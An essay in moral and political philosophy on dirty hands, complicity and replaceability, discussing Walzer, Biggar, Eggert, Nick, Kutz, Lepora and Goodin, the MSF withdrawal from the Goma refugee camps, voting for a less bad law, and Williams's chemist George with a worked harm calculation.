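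The theologian Nigel Biggar rejects the idea of dirty hands, though he is not a consequentialist. In *Compromise*, he describes himself as temperamentally "more Jesuit than Lutheran", and he thinks a paradox usually means that someone took a wrong turn earlier in the argument. He holds that every compromise gives up something good, and that whoever makes one should feel agent-regret, the regret of having caused a loss rather than only witnessed it. But he distinguishes this regret from guilt, and holds that a person whose compromise was right has nothing to repent. Biggar thinks this matters in practice because hearing it may be all that saves a conscientious person from self-destruction. He also offers several tests for recognising a bad compromise.

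When a moral rule seems to forbid the right act, Biggar narrows the rule. He describes a British officer at Termoli, in Italy, during the Second World War. A shell had killed a young boy's parents and torn open his abdomen, and the officer shot the screaming child to end his suffering. Biggar concludes that the rule against intentionally killing the innocent does not cover that case. He treats the hidden bombs in the same way, reserving the word "torture" for something wicked by definition and using "aggressive interrogation" for inflicting pain as a proportionate last resort to save innocent people. He would keep such interrogation illegal but thinks it can be moral.

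The two cases are less alike than Biggar suggests. The officer acted for the boy's sake, and Biggar can reasonably presume that the boy would have consented, so nobody has grounds for complaint. The prisoner suffers for the sake of other people and has agreed to nothing. Biggar's new name for the interrogation may describe the interrogator's motives more accurately, but it doesn't change what the prisoner suffers. His view is convincing when the person harmed is also the one who benefits, but much less so when one person is harmed for the sake of another.

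### Is the order right?

Absolutists about torture think no emergency could make it right, so the leader ought to refuse. If he gives the order, he is simply guilty, and there is no paradox. Absolutists usually hold this view about only a few acts, such as torture, rape and intentionally killing the innocent. An absolutist could therefore allow the candidate's deal with the ward boss if she thinks the rule against corrupt bargains has exceptions.

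If the leader follows this view, the people in the apartment buildings will die. Absolutists can answthat the bombers, not the leader, will have killed them. Walzer has written that absolutism, at the point of disaster, is a refusal to think about what it means for the heavens to fall. Yet he has moved some way towards the absolutists. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) and a later essay, he allowed leaders to kill innocent people deliberately only in a "supreme emergency", when the survival of a whole community is at stake. He thought Britain's bombing of German cities met this standard early in the Second World War but not later. The deal with the ward boss falls far short of it, and a few bombs in a city probably do too, although Walzer has since agreed that the standard can be lower in peacetime.

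Threshold deontologists think that when enough is at stake, a constraint no longer forbids an act it would otherwise rule out, so a leader who orders the act does nothing wrong. Walzer's view is similar, except that he thinks the leader still does wrong.

A person can also doubt that the order is right without being an absolutist. Hall (2026), in *Seductions of Power*, asks how a real leader could know that it is. In the usual example, the police have the right man and torture makes him reveal the truth in time. Real police only suspect that they have the right man, and people under torture say many false things. Officials who ask for permission always say that this time it is necessary. The leader is also badly placed to judge, because it is flattering to think that he is giving up his innocence for the public good. Hall calls the theory seductive for this reason. He concludes that a responsible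 leader would strongly resist any advice to dirty his hands.

Hall accepts that dirty hands could be justified in some case, but he objects that people who believe in dirty hands will find too many such cases. The same warning applies to anyone considering a well-paid or prestigious post in an institution they disapprove of, since they too have reasons to want to conclude that taking it is justified.

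### What a right choice can leave owing

The best argument that the order wrongs someone starts from what the agent owes afterwards. Eggert begins with a real case from September 2002, when Magnus Gäfgen kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy in Frankfurt. Four days later the police had him in custody, but after hours of questioning he would not say where the boy was. Wolfgang Daschner, the city's deputy police chief, feared that the child was about to die and ordered his officers to threaten Gäfgen with torture. Gäfgen then talked, but he had already killed the boy. In 2004 a court convicted Daschner but gave him only a warning and a suspended fine, which is close to what Walzer wanted for such people. Gäfgen later won 3,000 euros in compensation from the state.

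Eggert argues against what she calls political consequentialism, the view that a politician's job is to produce good outcomes for the community, so a leader who sacrifices one person to save many has only done his duty and his hands are clean. She replies that only the good of the many justifies such an act, and that the person sacrificed has neither given up his rights nor done anything to lose them. Suppose a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Even if he may do this, he kills someone who had a right not to be killed, and saving the five does not cancel that right. He is therefore left with a moral remainder, in that he may owe an apology or some other repair, and it is fitting for him to feel remorse.

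Some philosophers try to avoid this result by defining rights more narrowly, so that a person has a right against torture except when torture is justified. Eggert objects that this makes the right useless as a reason, because we would have to decide whether we may torture a man before we could find out whether he has the right. Biggar's practice of narrowing the rule until it fits the case is open to a similar objection.

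Eggert's argument will not convert a thoroughgoing consequentialist, who doesn't believe in rights that hold independently of outcomes. She recognises that such a person can accept that the world forces hard choices on people and still deny that any wrong remains after the best choice is made, though she thinks this account would miss something. The disagreement is about whether, in cases like the trolley, the bystander who diverted it owes the dead man's family more than a passer-by does. Most people would say that he does, if only a visit and an explanation, and consequentialists have to treat this sense of obligation as another useful habit.

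Daschner's case is a weaker test than the trolley case because Gäfgen caused the emergency himself. Nick (2025), in *Do Dirty-Handed Public Officials Owe Reparations?*, holds that an agent owes no reparations to a victim who created the situation that forced the choice. If she is right, Daschner may have been justified without owing Gäfgen anything.

Nick's own example, the cover-up that followed the Claudy bombing, has innocent victims. On 31 July 1972 three car bombs killed nine people, three of them children, in the Northern Irish village. A Police Ombudsman's report in 2010 found that a government minister, a cardinal and the chief constable had covered up the suspected involvement of a priest, whom the Church then moved across the border. The three officials may have feared that arresting him would set off more killing. Nick assumes for the sake of argument that this was their motive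 and that they chose the lesser evil. Even so, they knowingly denied justice to the survivors and the bereaved. The government eventually apologised to them and, after a long legal fight, they received a confidential settlement without any admission of liability.

Levy holds that the officials are not to blame, because every option open to them involved a wrong. Nick answers that they can still owe reparations. She borrows an example from the philosopher David Miller, in which a man who is walking carefully stumbles and knocks someone over. He has done nothing wrong, but he should be the first to help the other person up, because he caused the fall. If blameless accidents can create obligations, so can choices that people make deliberately, knowing who will suffer.

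This suggests a change to Walzer's argument. He infers the politician's guilt directly from the wrong, but someone can accept that the order wrongs the prisoner and still doubt that a leader with no better option is guilty. Either way, the leader still owes the prisoner something. In a footnote, Walzer mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that a justified breach of a rule might leave a duty to make reparations. Such a duty is easier to defend than guilt and probably more useful to the victims.

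### Joining a flawed practice

Walzer's leader gives the order himself, once, in an emergency, while holding an office he can't immediately leave. People who join a flawed practice to improve it are usually in a different position.

First, other people do most of the wrong. The prison doctor, for example, does not beat anyone. Jennifer Rubenstein, a political theorist, has studied aid agencies that brought food and medicine to refugee camps where armed factions exploited the supplies. If the agencies left, they abandoned people in need, and if they stayed, they helped to prolong the fighting. Rubenstein calls this "spattered hands" rather than "dirty hands", because the agencies themselves do not intend any harm. Many jobs involve both. The inspector's hands are spattered by a trade that other people run, but he also dirties them himself by signing statements he knows to be false.

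Walzer comes closest to the subject when he discusses firing squads. Some squads load a few of the rifles with blanks, so that no member knows whether he fired a real bullet. Walzer thinks this is a kindness to soldiers who rightly believe that the execution is just. He then imagines a man who believes that the victim is innocent but joins the squad anyway, for a weighty reason. If this man takes his belief seriously, the blanks can't comfort him, because he knows that he is guilty even if he had good reason to take part. So Walzer does not think that a person escapes guilt by sharing a wrong with others. A doctor who treats the victim is much further from the killing than a man with a rifle, though, and how much of the wrong she shares is a question about complicity.

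Repetition is a further problem. Camus's assassins kill once and die for it. Walzer thinks that a politician who commits a definite wrong can accept a definite penalty, and that his hands are then about as clean as anyone's. But the inspector in the earlier example signs 950 certificates in a year and starts again the next year. It is hard to take an apology seriously from someone who plans to do the same thing tomorrow. Demetris Tillyris argues that politics itself involves repeated wrongdoing, and that politicians have to get used to dirty hands because they will never be clean. But a prison doctor who has got used to the beatings is probably less likely to report them. Tillyris (2023), in *Dirty hands as a 'weapon of the weak'*, also argues that the problem is not limited to powerful leaders in rare emergencies. That makes it relevant to junior staff as well as to ministers.

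Eggert regards dirty hands as an emergency measure, and thinks that people who resort to it should also try to change the circumstances that made it necessary. She mentions Carne Ross, a British diplomat who left his profession over the Iraq War. He had to make moral sacrifices so often that dirty hands were no longer the exception.

The most important difference is that people can usually decline to join. Walzer says that his two politicians in an important sense chose to face their dilemmas. The candidate, by running, committed himself to trying to win. Walzer thinks other people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things, much as they have a legal right not to incriminate themselves. A doctor who has not yet applied to the prison still has that right. She can't say, as the leader can, that she had no acceptable alternative. If she takes the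 job and later has to either falsify a record or abandon a patient, that is partly because she chose to work there when she could have worked somewhere else.

Philosophers disagree about whether refusing keeps a person's hands clean. Walzer thinks a leader who refuses to order torture fails his citizens but keeps his hands clean. Nick (2019) argues in *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies* that someone who faces such a conflict can no longer keep clean hands, because either choice violates something of great moral importance. Her view is plausible for a doctor with an injured prisoner in front of her, but much less plausible for a doctor reading the job advertisement, who has no patients at the prison to abandon. If Nick is right about the first doctor, the second has another reason to think hard before she applies.

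Victor Tadros defends joining an unjust war to make one's own side fight with more restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a single recruit is unlikely to restrain an army enough to make up for what it would order him to do. It offers a more sympathetic view of a conscript who limits the harm where he can and looks for a chance to desert. It also discusses extrication, which means temporarily staying in a wrongful practice to end it, or to leave it with less harm than an immediate exit would cause. A new leader who inherits an unjust war might continue it briefly if sudden withdrawal would expose innocent people to worse harm, but he can plead necessity only while he is actually working to withdraw.

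Several parts of the theory still apply to people who join, including the requirement that the act be right on balance. They have to meet this requirement more than once, because a good reason for taking a post does not justify everything a person then does in it. The inspector, for instance, should keep checking whether the governor would now let him free some captives without signing certificates for the rest.

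Guilt also keeps some of its value. Bernard Williams, a British philosopher whom Hall quotes, thought that only politicians who are troubled by the wrong in such acts have much chance of avoiding them when they are unnecessary. A participant who notices that the work no longer troubles him has reason to reconsider whether he should be there. But being troubled doesn't show that he should stay, since a person can feel wretched for years in a job that does no good. Weber's suffering politician is a poor model for him, because it lets him treat his own unhappiness as making up for the wrong he does.

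The idea of a moral remainder applies best here, because it doesn't require an emergency or a leader. Even if joining was the best thing the participant could do, he owes something to the particular people he has wronged, and he can start making amends before he leaves. The inspector could keep a private record of every captive whose papers he falsified, with each person's name, where the raiders captured him and which ship carried him away. If a court or a bishop ever became willing to listen, that record might help free some of them.

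## Complicity: when helping means sharing in the wrong

The prison doctor and the inspector at the slave port both work within a wrongful practice that other people mostly carry out. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone in that position complicit. Some look at the difference she makes to the wrong, and others at whether she meant to take part. Catholic theologians first ask whether she shares the wrongdoer's aim, and then how close her help is to the wrong and why she gives it.

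These accounts often agree, but they differ on the aid agencies that worked in 1994 in the Rwandan refugee camps around Goma, in what was then Zaire.

### The camps at Goma

Between April and July 1994, extremists in Rwanda's government and army organised the murder of 800,000 to a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A mainly Tutsi rebel army then drove out the government, whose leaders fled abroad. Hundreds of thousands of Hutu civilians went with them, some under threat and others because they feared reprisals. Between 13 and 17 July, 500,000 to 800,000 people reached Goma, according to *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet, 2026), a history based on the archives of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF).

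Cholera broke out within days. MSF surveyed Katale, one of the camps, and found that 8.3 per cent of the people there had died in twenty days. Assuming that a million refugees had arrived and that the other camps were as bad, it calculated that as many as 80,000 might have died. With the lower population figures, the same rate gives roughly 40,000 to 66,000 deaths.

By early August the agencies were getting the epidemic under control, and their staff could see who ran the camps. The leaders of the genocide drew up the lists the agencies used to distribute food. At Mugunga camp, a United Nations official estimated that the defeated army was taking 40 to 60 per cent of the aid. At Katale, the agencies supplied food for 220,000 registered refugees, although an aid coordinator put the real number at no more than 140,000. By that estimate there were at least 80,000 spare rations, yet 10 per cent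 of the refugees there were malnourished. Militias killed people who wanted to go home, and the leaders said openly that they meant to continue the war and complete the genocide.

On 2 November, fifteen agencies warned that they might leave. Their statement said that aid workers were outraged to be "becoming unwilling accomplices".

### Making a difference

On a causal account, a person is complicit to the extent that her contribution makes a difference to the wrong, even though the wrongdoer still has to decide to act. A man who lends a burglar the only ladder in the village is more complicit than one who lends him a torch he could have managed without. A neighbour who merely hopes the burglary succeeds is not complicit.

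The causal account works best when people help in very different ways. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, set up the camps without separating soldiers from civilians, which gave the army a hiding place. A nurse who vaccinated children against measles helped the army very little. The account explains why UNHCR bears more responsibility, and it also implies that an agency that stays should reduce the amount the leaders can take. In the Tanzanian camps where MSF's French section worked, international staff supervised the distribution of food to individual families. The section's coordinator saw no sign of large-scale theft there, though the leaders still taxed the refugees' food and wages.

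A causal account is in most trouble when so many people contribute that none of them seems to matter. In February 1945 about 8,000 Allied airmen took part in the bombing of Dresden, which started a firestorm and killed tens of thousands of people. If any one crew had stayed at home, the city would have burned just the same. The account then seems to clear the airmen one at a time until nobody is left to answer for the raid. Some 80 agencies were working around Goma, and nearly all of them could have said that the army would eat with or without their help. (The related defence, that a replacement would do the same work, raises problems of its own.)

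Chiara Lepora, an MSF doctor, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a partial answer in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They judge a contribution by what the helper could have expected beforehand, because morality is supposed to guide people before they act. Someone whose help had a fair chance of being essential is therefore complicit even if it turned out not to matter. This covers an agency that happened to be one of several suppliers, but it helps much less with Dresden, where each airman could have known in advance that the raid did not depend on him.

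### Doing one's part

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz made the bombing of Dresden the central example of his book *Complicity* (2000). He regards the raid as inhumane and strategically worthless, and thinks this should have been obvious at the time. He argues that every airman is accountable for the firestorm because each one intended to do his part in bombing the city. Kutz calls an intention to do one's part in a group's action a participatory intention, and he holds that anyone who has one is accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make".

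In the chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz treats a participatory intention as enough to give an airman who took part in the bombing of Dresden something to answer for. How much he owes, and to whom, is a separate question. The essay *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* suggests that he owes regret, memory, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with post-war Germany. A person who spent the war at home in Iowa owes none of this. There would be something morally wrong with an airman who said he did not care what happened in Dresden because he had no effect on the number of dead.

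That seems right, and it also explains why Walzer's soldier in the firing squad cannot take comfort in the blank cartridges. He joined the squad to do his part in an execution, whether or not his own rifle held a blank.

Kutz's account is harder to apply to people who help but do not join. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review, mentions one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, a postman in Nazi Germany who delivers death sentences and plans for the Holocaust along with the ordinary mail. Suppose he knows what some of the envelopes contain. He intends to deliver letters, and he may hate the regime. It is hard to say either that he intends to do his part in murder or that he has nothing to answer for.

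Kutz could reply that the postman intends to do his part in the work of the German state, and that this work included murder. But then a clerk who issued dog licences was also doing his part. The answer depends on how broadly one describes the group's activity, and Kutz's principle needs some way to settle that. Lepora and Goodin avoid the problem by holding that someone who knowingly contributes to a wrong is complicit in it, even if he does not share the wrongdoer's purpose or act jointly with him. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues for expanding Kutz's principle so that knowing participation is enough.

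At Goma, no agency intended to do its part in rebuilding an army, so Kutz's principle does not implicate the agencies in the militias' plan. It does apply to the relief operation, which they ran together, deliberately dividing up the work so that some brought water, some distributed food and others ran clinics. Staff of MSF's Dutch section argued that they were not really supporting the killers, because they were treating women and children and did not provide food. This defence is reasonable on a causal account but weaker on Kutz's, because if the joint operation fed an army, the clinic staff share in accountability for that too. They were counting on the other agencies' food to keep their patients alive, so they could hardly disclaim responsibility for it.

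### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic theologians have a longer tradition of thinking about such cases, because priests had to advise the people who confessed to them. In the early twentieth century, the manuals used to train priests in the United States covered these cases at length. In *Cooperation with Evil Reconsidered*, Rubio (2017) explains the main distinction, which is between formal and material cooperation. Formal cooperation means helping a wrongdoer while sharing his wrongful intention. According to the manuals, this is never permissible. Material cooperation means doing something good or neutral in itself while foreseeing, but not intending, that it will help a wrongdoer. This is permissible if the reason for doing it is serious enough.

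How serious the reason has to be depends partly on whether the help is immediate, meaning practically part of the wrong, or more distant. Ulshafer (1992), in *On the Morality of Legislative Compromise*, contrasts a man who poisons someone on a mafia boss's orders with a pharmacist who sells chemicals knowing that some customer might misuse them. It also matters how easily the wrongdoer could find the same help elsewhere. Thomas Slater, who wrote one of the manuals, summed up the approach: the graver the sin and the closer and more indispensable the help, the graver the reason must be. Theologians also consider "scandal", the danger of leading others into wrongdoing by example, which overlaps with what this debate calls legitimation.

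The manuals were often surprisingly lenient. A servant could sometimes carry letters to his employer's lover, or even drive customers to a brothel. Young women who worked in a French condom factory had to leave, but only once they had found other jobs. Rubio admires this flexibility but thinks the manuals' authors worried too little about wrongs such as racism and poverty, which continue whatever one person does. Flawed practices are wrongs of this kind, so someone who relies on the manuals may excuse herself too easily.

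The distinction is most useful when two people do the same thing for different reasons. Two doctors at Mugunga might each treat a wounded soldier, one because the soldier is in pain and the other because she wants him fit for the invasion. Both affect the war in the same way, but only the second doctor is taking part in it.

The hardest case, which the philosopher Alexander Pruss discusses in *Cooperation, also with evildoers*, is a doctor in a Nazi concentration camp who selects the prisoners too sick to work, knowing that the guards will gas them. He says that if he refused, another doctor would pick more people. He could claim that he intends only to give accurate medical assessments, or to keep the number of deaths down, and that his cooperation is therefore material. But nearly anyone who helps with a killing could describe his intention narrowly enough to leave the killing out. Pruss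 finds it hard to say whether the doctor's claim could succeed.

Pruss suggests a way to test such claims. Suppose a modern researcher wants data from lethal Nazi experiments on hypothermia. If she would still choose the Nazi data when equally good data were available from an innocent source, she probably wants the experimenters' project to succeed. The camp doctor might pass this test, since he might gladly save the same people in some other way. But the closeness of his help to the killing counts against him. The manuals put help that merges with the wrong itself in a separate class and usually forbade it, whatever the helper intended. So in the case where the distinction is most important, intention matters less than the theory's two main categories suggest.

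The doctor's case also suggests to Pruss that more than consequences matter. Even if a replacement would select more people, most people think the doctor should take any equally good course that keeps him out of the selections, including a less convenient one. Pruss also warns that people who cooperate can deceive themselves. Their protests grow fainter, and they may begin to admire how well the work is done.

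The agencies at Goma cooperated materially, and in July they had a very grave reason to do so. During the epidemic, 41 people in every 10,000 were dying each day at Katale. At the end of September, the board of MSF's French section heard that death rates were between 3 and 6 per 10,000. The board still found these figures alarming, but the emergency had eased, and the signs that the army was preparing for war had multiplied. By Slater's rule, the agencies needed a stronger reason to help in October than in July, but their reason had become weaker. This explains how people who had agreed in July could quarrel in the autumn, though it does not prove that the agencies had to leave.

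### Grading complicity

Lepora and Goodin offer the most detailed account of how complicity comes in degrees. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a short summary of their book, they define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. They call people who commit a wrong together "co-principals", each of whom bears full responsibility for it. The Dresden airmen seem to fit that description better than the definition of an accomplice. If so, Lepora and Goodin can agree with Kutz about the airmen without measuring what each contributed. They disagree with him about the postman.

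Lepora and Goodin argue that how much blame an accomplice deserves depends on four factors: how bad the main wrong is, how far the accomplice is responsible for helping, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Some of these have several parts, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out. The four factors apply to the agencies at Goma roughly as follows.

| Factor | The agencies at Goma |
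|---|---|
| Badness of the main wrong | Extreme: the leaders hid behind civilians while they prepared for more killing |
| Voluntariness: did the helper act freely? | Yes, since an agency could leave |
| Knowledge: did the helper know what the help would do? | Yes, from about August |
| Centrality: how likely is the wrong to depend on the help? | Quite likely for the food supply as a whole, unlikely for one clinic |
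| Proximity: how close is the help to the wrong? | Close for food that the leaders controlled, distant for a child's vaccination |
| Reversibility: can the helper undo it? | An agency could stop deliveries, but could not recover food that soldiers had eaten |
| Temporality: when does the help come? | While the wrong was going on |
| Planning role: did the helper make the plan? | No |
| Responsiveness: does the helper adapt to the wrongdoers? | To some extent, by working from the leaders' lists |
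| Shared purpose | None |

The factors don't add up to a score, and people will disagree about how to weigh help that is essential but distant against help that is close but easy to replace. The factors are still useful for comparing helpers. Lepora and Goodin class the original decision to admit soldiers and civilians to the same camps as definitely essential to what followed. Food and water during the epidemic were only potentially essential, because the army might have managed without what it stole. Lepora and Goodin also criticize UNHCR for hiring 300 people as camp police and letting the camp leader choose them.

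Lepora and Goodin also reject the excuse that the agencies looked away. One nurse said, "I close my eyes and I treat people". But the organisations knew that the leaders were taking aid and could foresee how they would use it, so Lepora and Goodin conclude that the organisations were complicit in the abuse of the refugees.

They also conclude that helping at the height of the epidemic was right, since the benefit outweighed the wrong of contributing. In their view, complicity is "still wrong in itself" even when it is the only way to achieve a greater good. The book opens with a young soldier who asked Lepora, after a medical talk in a war-torn country, whether he should use a condom when he raped someone. She had no doubt that he should not rape anyone, but she answered yes, because infection or an unwanted pregnancy would make the rape even worse for the woman.

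A consequentialist will ask what the word "wrong" adds here. Lepora and Goodin themselves say that when every option is wrong, people should choose mainly by the consequences, which already include the harm that soldiers do after eating stolen food. If an agency counts that harm and then subtracts more for complicity, it seems to count the same harm twice.

The best reply is that complicity leaves a moral remainder, meaning that it affects what the agency owes later even if it does not change which option is best. Suppose that soldiers who had lived on the agency's food crossed into Rwanda and burned down a village. The agency would owe the survivors something that a charity which never went to Goma would not, perhaps a truthful account of what it had supplied and to whom. Pruss's point about the camp doctor gives a second reply, that complicity is a reason to look for another way of achieving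 the same good, such as delivering food straight to families, even when it is not a strong enough reason to leave.

### Who left and who stayed

MSF is a federation whose national sections answered the question differently. In mid-October their coordinators met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to spend six weeks pressing governments and the UN to act before reviewing whether to stay. But on 28 October the French section's board voted to leave all the camps within a month. According to Binet, the section withdrew from Zaire in November and Tanzania in December, while the Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed.

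The French section thought that the medical emergency was over and that its presence was strengthening the killers' power and legitimacy. Dominique Martin, one of its programme managers, told the coordinator in Tanzania that the main problem was the leaders' control of the camps and that stolen aid was secondary. A proper census and honest food lists would therefore not have been enough to make the section stay. He added that MSF had only the duties it chose to take on. The section also had a more practical argument in Tanzania, where The Moscow Times' *Charity Quits Camps* reported that between 2 and 4 per cent of the refugees were malnourished, compared with about 7 per cent of local people.

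The sections that stayed replied that the refugees still needed them. A Dutch memo argued that MSF could not choose whom to treat, because doctors are not judges and had no evidence of who was guilty, and that the agencies would have nothing more to report to the outside world once they left. José Antonio Bastos, the Spanish coordinator in Tanzania, thought that camps of 400,000 refugees might contain 50,000 militiamen, and he felt that leaving would punish the innocent for what the guilty had done. The Belgians tried to reduce the leaders' control over the aid from inside, a strategy they called "humanitarian resistance", and the Dutch collected evidence to use in lobbying.

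None of this ended the leaders' control. The UN Security Council did not send the police force the agencies had asked for. Samantha Bolton, an MSF press officer, recalled that after the joint statement of 2 November the militias moved to new bases just outside the camps and set up civilian groups to deal with the agencies, but stayed in charge. In July 1995 the Belgian and Dutch sections decided to leave as well because nothing had improved, and they were gone by the end of the year.

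The French section ended its own complicity by leaving, but it probably did little to weaken the leaders. Fiona Terry, its coordinator in Tanzania, agreed with the moral case for withdrawal but warned Paris that leaving alone would have little impact in Tanzania, and that other MSF sections were ready to take over its clinics. A joint departure would have put far more pressure on the UN and the militias. Alex Parisel, the Belgian coordinator in Goma, thought the agencies' joint threat had more effect than the French withdrawal, though he doubted that all of them would have carried it out.

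The MSF sections that stayed had a respectable case in November 1994, but only if they could change something. In early October, MSF's operations directors had listed signs that it might be time to leave, including military training in the camps and the clear diversion of aid to the army. Reports of both were already coming in. Yet the sections stayed for another year without a firm deadline. Someone who stays to reform a practice should decide in advance what would count as failure and when she will check for it.

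### Voting for a less bad law

A legislator can face a similar choice. Suppose she believes that slavery is always wrong but cannot win a vote to abolish it, and she must decide whether to vote for a bill that would free enslaved children but leave their parents enslaved. Catholic writers usually discuss the same kind of problem in connection with abortion, which they consider a grave wrong and many other people do not.

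She does not want the parents to remain enslaved, so her cooperation is at most material. Ulshafer quotes three conditions that Cardinal John O'Connor of New York set for supporting an imperfect bill. The bill must be stricter than the existing law, it must not stand in the way of stricter laws later, and there must be no realistic chance of passing a stricter one now. Supporters must also make clear that they do not think the bill is ideal and will keep pressing for more. Pope John Paul II took a similar position in 1995. In a passage that the Jesuit theologian James Bretzke quotes in the Catholic magazine America, the pope denied that voting for such a bill is illicit cooperation with an unjust law and called it "a legitimate and proper attempt to limit its evil aspects".

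A causal account supports him. The parents will be enslaved whether the bill passes or fails, so her vote adds nothing to the wrong they suffer. This holds only if the real alternative is the existing law. If a bill to free everyone could have passed a month later, her vote might have helped keep the parents enslaved, and O'Connor's first condition guards against that.

Kutz's account gives a less settled answer. If the bill passes by 60 votes to 40, her vote makes no difference, but she is still accountable for what the majority does together. One could say that the majority frees the children, or that it passes a slave law, particularly if the bill repeals the old code and writes the parents' enslavement into a new one. It seems odd for her complicity to depend on how the bill is drafted when the same people go free either way. Still, many legislators would find it harder to vote for the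 version that re-enacts the parents' enslavement, and they might reasonably ask for a different draft.

If she abstains, she may still share in the wrong. Ulshafer describes "negative" cooperation, which is failing to prevent a wrong that one has a duty to prevent, and suggests that a legislator may sometimes be obliged to vote for the less harmful bill. By contrast, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, whom Rubio quotes, advised voters before the 2004 American presidential election that people who face two intolerable options should choose neither and should resist whoever framed the choice. This advice is easier to accept for one voter among millions than for a legislator whose vote might decide whether the children go free.

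Her position is also better than that of the agencies at Goma, because she reduces the wrong without giving the wrongdoers anything they can use. That changes if the bill's sponsors win the last few votes they need by adding a clause that forces free towns to return people who have escaped. The bill then fails O'Connor's second condition, because it makes the law worse for some people. Even if it frees many more people than it sends back, those it sends back have a complaint against her that the parents do not.

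## "If I refuse, someone worse will do it"

People in much less terrible jobs make the same excuse as the concentration camp doctor, that a replacement would do worse. Sometimes they are at least right that they would be replaced, as Rebekah Stewart was at Guantánamo Bay. The excuse depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if one refused.

Philosophers often discuss this argument through Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist, in *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children (University of Notre Dame, *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*). An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical warfare. George says no, because he opposes chemical warfare.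 The older man replies that he isn't keen on it either, but that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster.

The argument for accepting runs like this:

1. The laboratory will fill the post whether or not George takes it.
2. George would do less harm in it than the person who would replace him.
3. So if George takes it, nobody will be worse off than they would have been, and some people will be better off.
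4. So George may take it.

People often assert that someone else will do the job if they refuse, and assume that this person will do it worse. Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, separates the two claims, using the example of a campaign strategist who smears his candidate's opponent. The first claim may be true, but it doesn't justify much. The strategist would have a much better justification if his replacement would be more vicious, but Applbaum thinks this second claim doesn't hold. It doesn't follow from the first, because the other people willing to do the job may include some who are kinder than he is.

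The third step also assumes more than it seems to. If George slows the research or redirects it, the laboratory may develop a different weapon, and an army may use it on different people. Fewer people might suffer overall, but those who did would be worse off because George took the job. He harms nobody only if everyone who suffers from his work would otherwise have suffered at least as much.

### A worked example

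Suppose the usual holder of a post causes 100 units of harm a year, a more careful candidate would cause 80, and an empty post would cause none. Let *p* be the chance that the employer fills the post with someone of the usual kind if the careful candidate refuses. Refusing then leads to 100*p* units of harm a year on average and joining leads to 80, so joining reduces harm only if *p* is more than 0.8.

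At *p* = 0.9, refusing leads to 90 units of harm and joining to 80, so joining prevents 10. But suppose her good name makes the work look respectable, and this legitimation causes another 15 units of harm by attracting money and quietening critics. Joining now leads to 95 units, 5 more than refusing, and would reduce harm only if *p* were above 0.95. If legitimation added more than 20 units, joining would be worse than refusing even if the employer were certain to replace her.

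Being slightly better than one's replacement is therefore rarely enough. If someone would cause 99 units of harm instead of 100, joining reduces the expected harm only if the chance that the employer would replace her is more than 99 per cent, even if her joining does no harm through legitimation. A 2 per cent chance of leaving the post empty is worth 2 units, twice what she would save by joining, yet people tend to treat such a chance as zero. Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that it is a mistake to ignore small chances when the stakes are high. His example is a nuclear engineer, who should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

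The time it takes to replace her also matters. Suppose the employer is certain to find someone else but needs three months to do it. In the first year, refusing leads to 75 units of harm and joining leads to 80. The totals are equal after fifteen months, so joining leads to less total harm only if she stays longer than that.

### What the sum leaves out

The example so far assumes a single post, which the keener candidate gets only if the careful one turns it down. But many organisations have more posts than good applicants, and a growing laboratory might hire both. At *p* = 0.9, a one-in-ten chance that it hires the keener candidate as well adds 10 units to the expected harm from joining, which cancels the gain. If it would hire him in any case, she replaces nobody and adds her 80 units of harm to his 100.

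A shortage of applicants also lowers *p*. An employer who raises the salary or makes a second offer probably doesn't expect to replace her easily. So the better the offer, the more reason she has to doubt that someone else would take the job on the same terms.

If George does keep the keen chemist out, that man will still need a job. He might go into cancer research, in which case George has done some extra good, or he might go to another weapons laboratory. Even if *p* is 1, so that joining prevents 20 units of harm, the benefit disappears if the keen chemist causes 20 units of harm at the other laboratory that he would not otherwise have caused. He may in turn keep a third chemist out of that laboratory, and nobody can trace such a chain very far.

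It also matters what George would do if he refused the job. *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Glover, 1975) discusses a scientist who makes the same excuse for working on chemical and biological weapons. A scientist who refuses for moral reasons can look for the most useful research he can do, whereas the other applicants probably don't choose their work by its usefulness. The good he does elsewhere may therefore outweigh the extra harm done by a keener scientist who takes the weapons job. Glover admits that this won't always be so. He imagines a scientist with a large family, little money and almost no prospect of another job, which is close to George's position.

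Glover also argues that colleagues who respect the scientist will think slightly better of weapons research if he joins it. One could object that anyone who took the post would have this effect, but Glover replies that this ignores the good a principled refusal can do. Someone who turns the job down on moral grounds makes the work a little less respectable, while an applicant whom the laboratory rejects will grumble about the lack of jobs. The person who refuses can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Such acts, Glover writes, "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

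The legitimation cost in the worked example should therefore include the protest she gives up by joining. For most people this loss will be small because, as Glover says, few of us attract as much notice as Bertrand Russell did. Joining may also do some good, since someone inside the laboratory might persuade colleagues to be more careful or learn something the public ought to know.

The job might also change George. To do less harm than his rival, he would probably have to work as slowly as he could without getting dismissed. Glover doubts that anyone can deceive an employer this way for years without becoming dishonest in the rest of his life. He also thinks George might become so disgusted with himself that he would find it hard to act morally at all.

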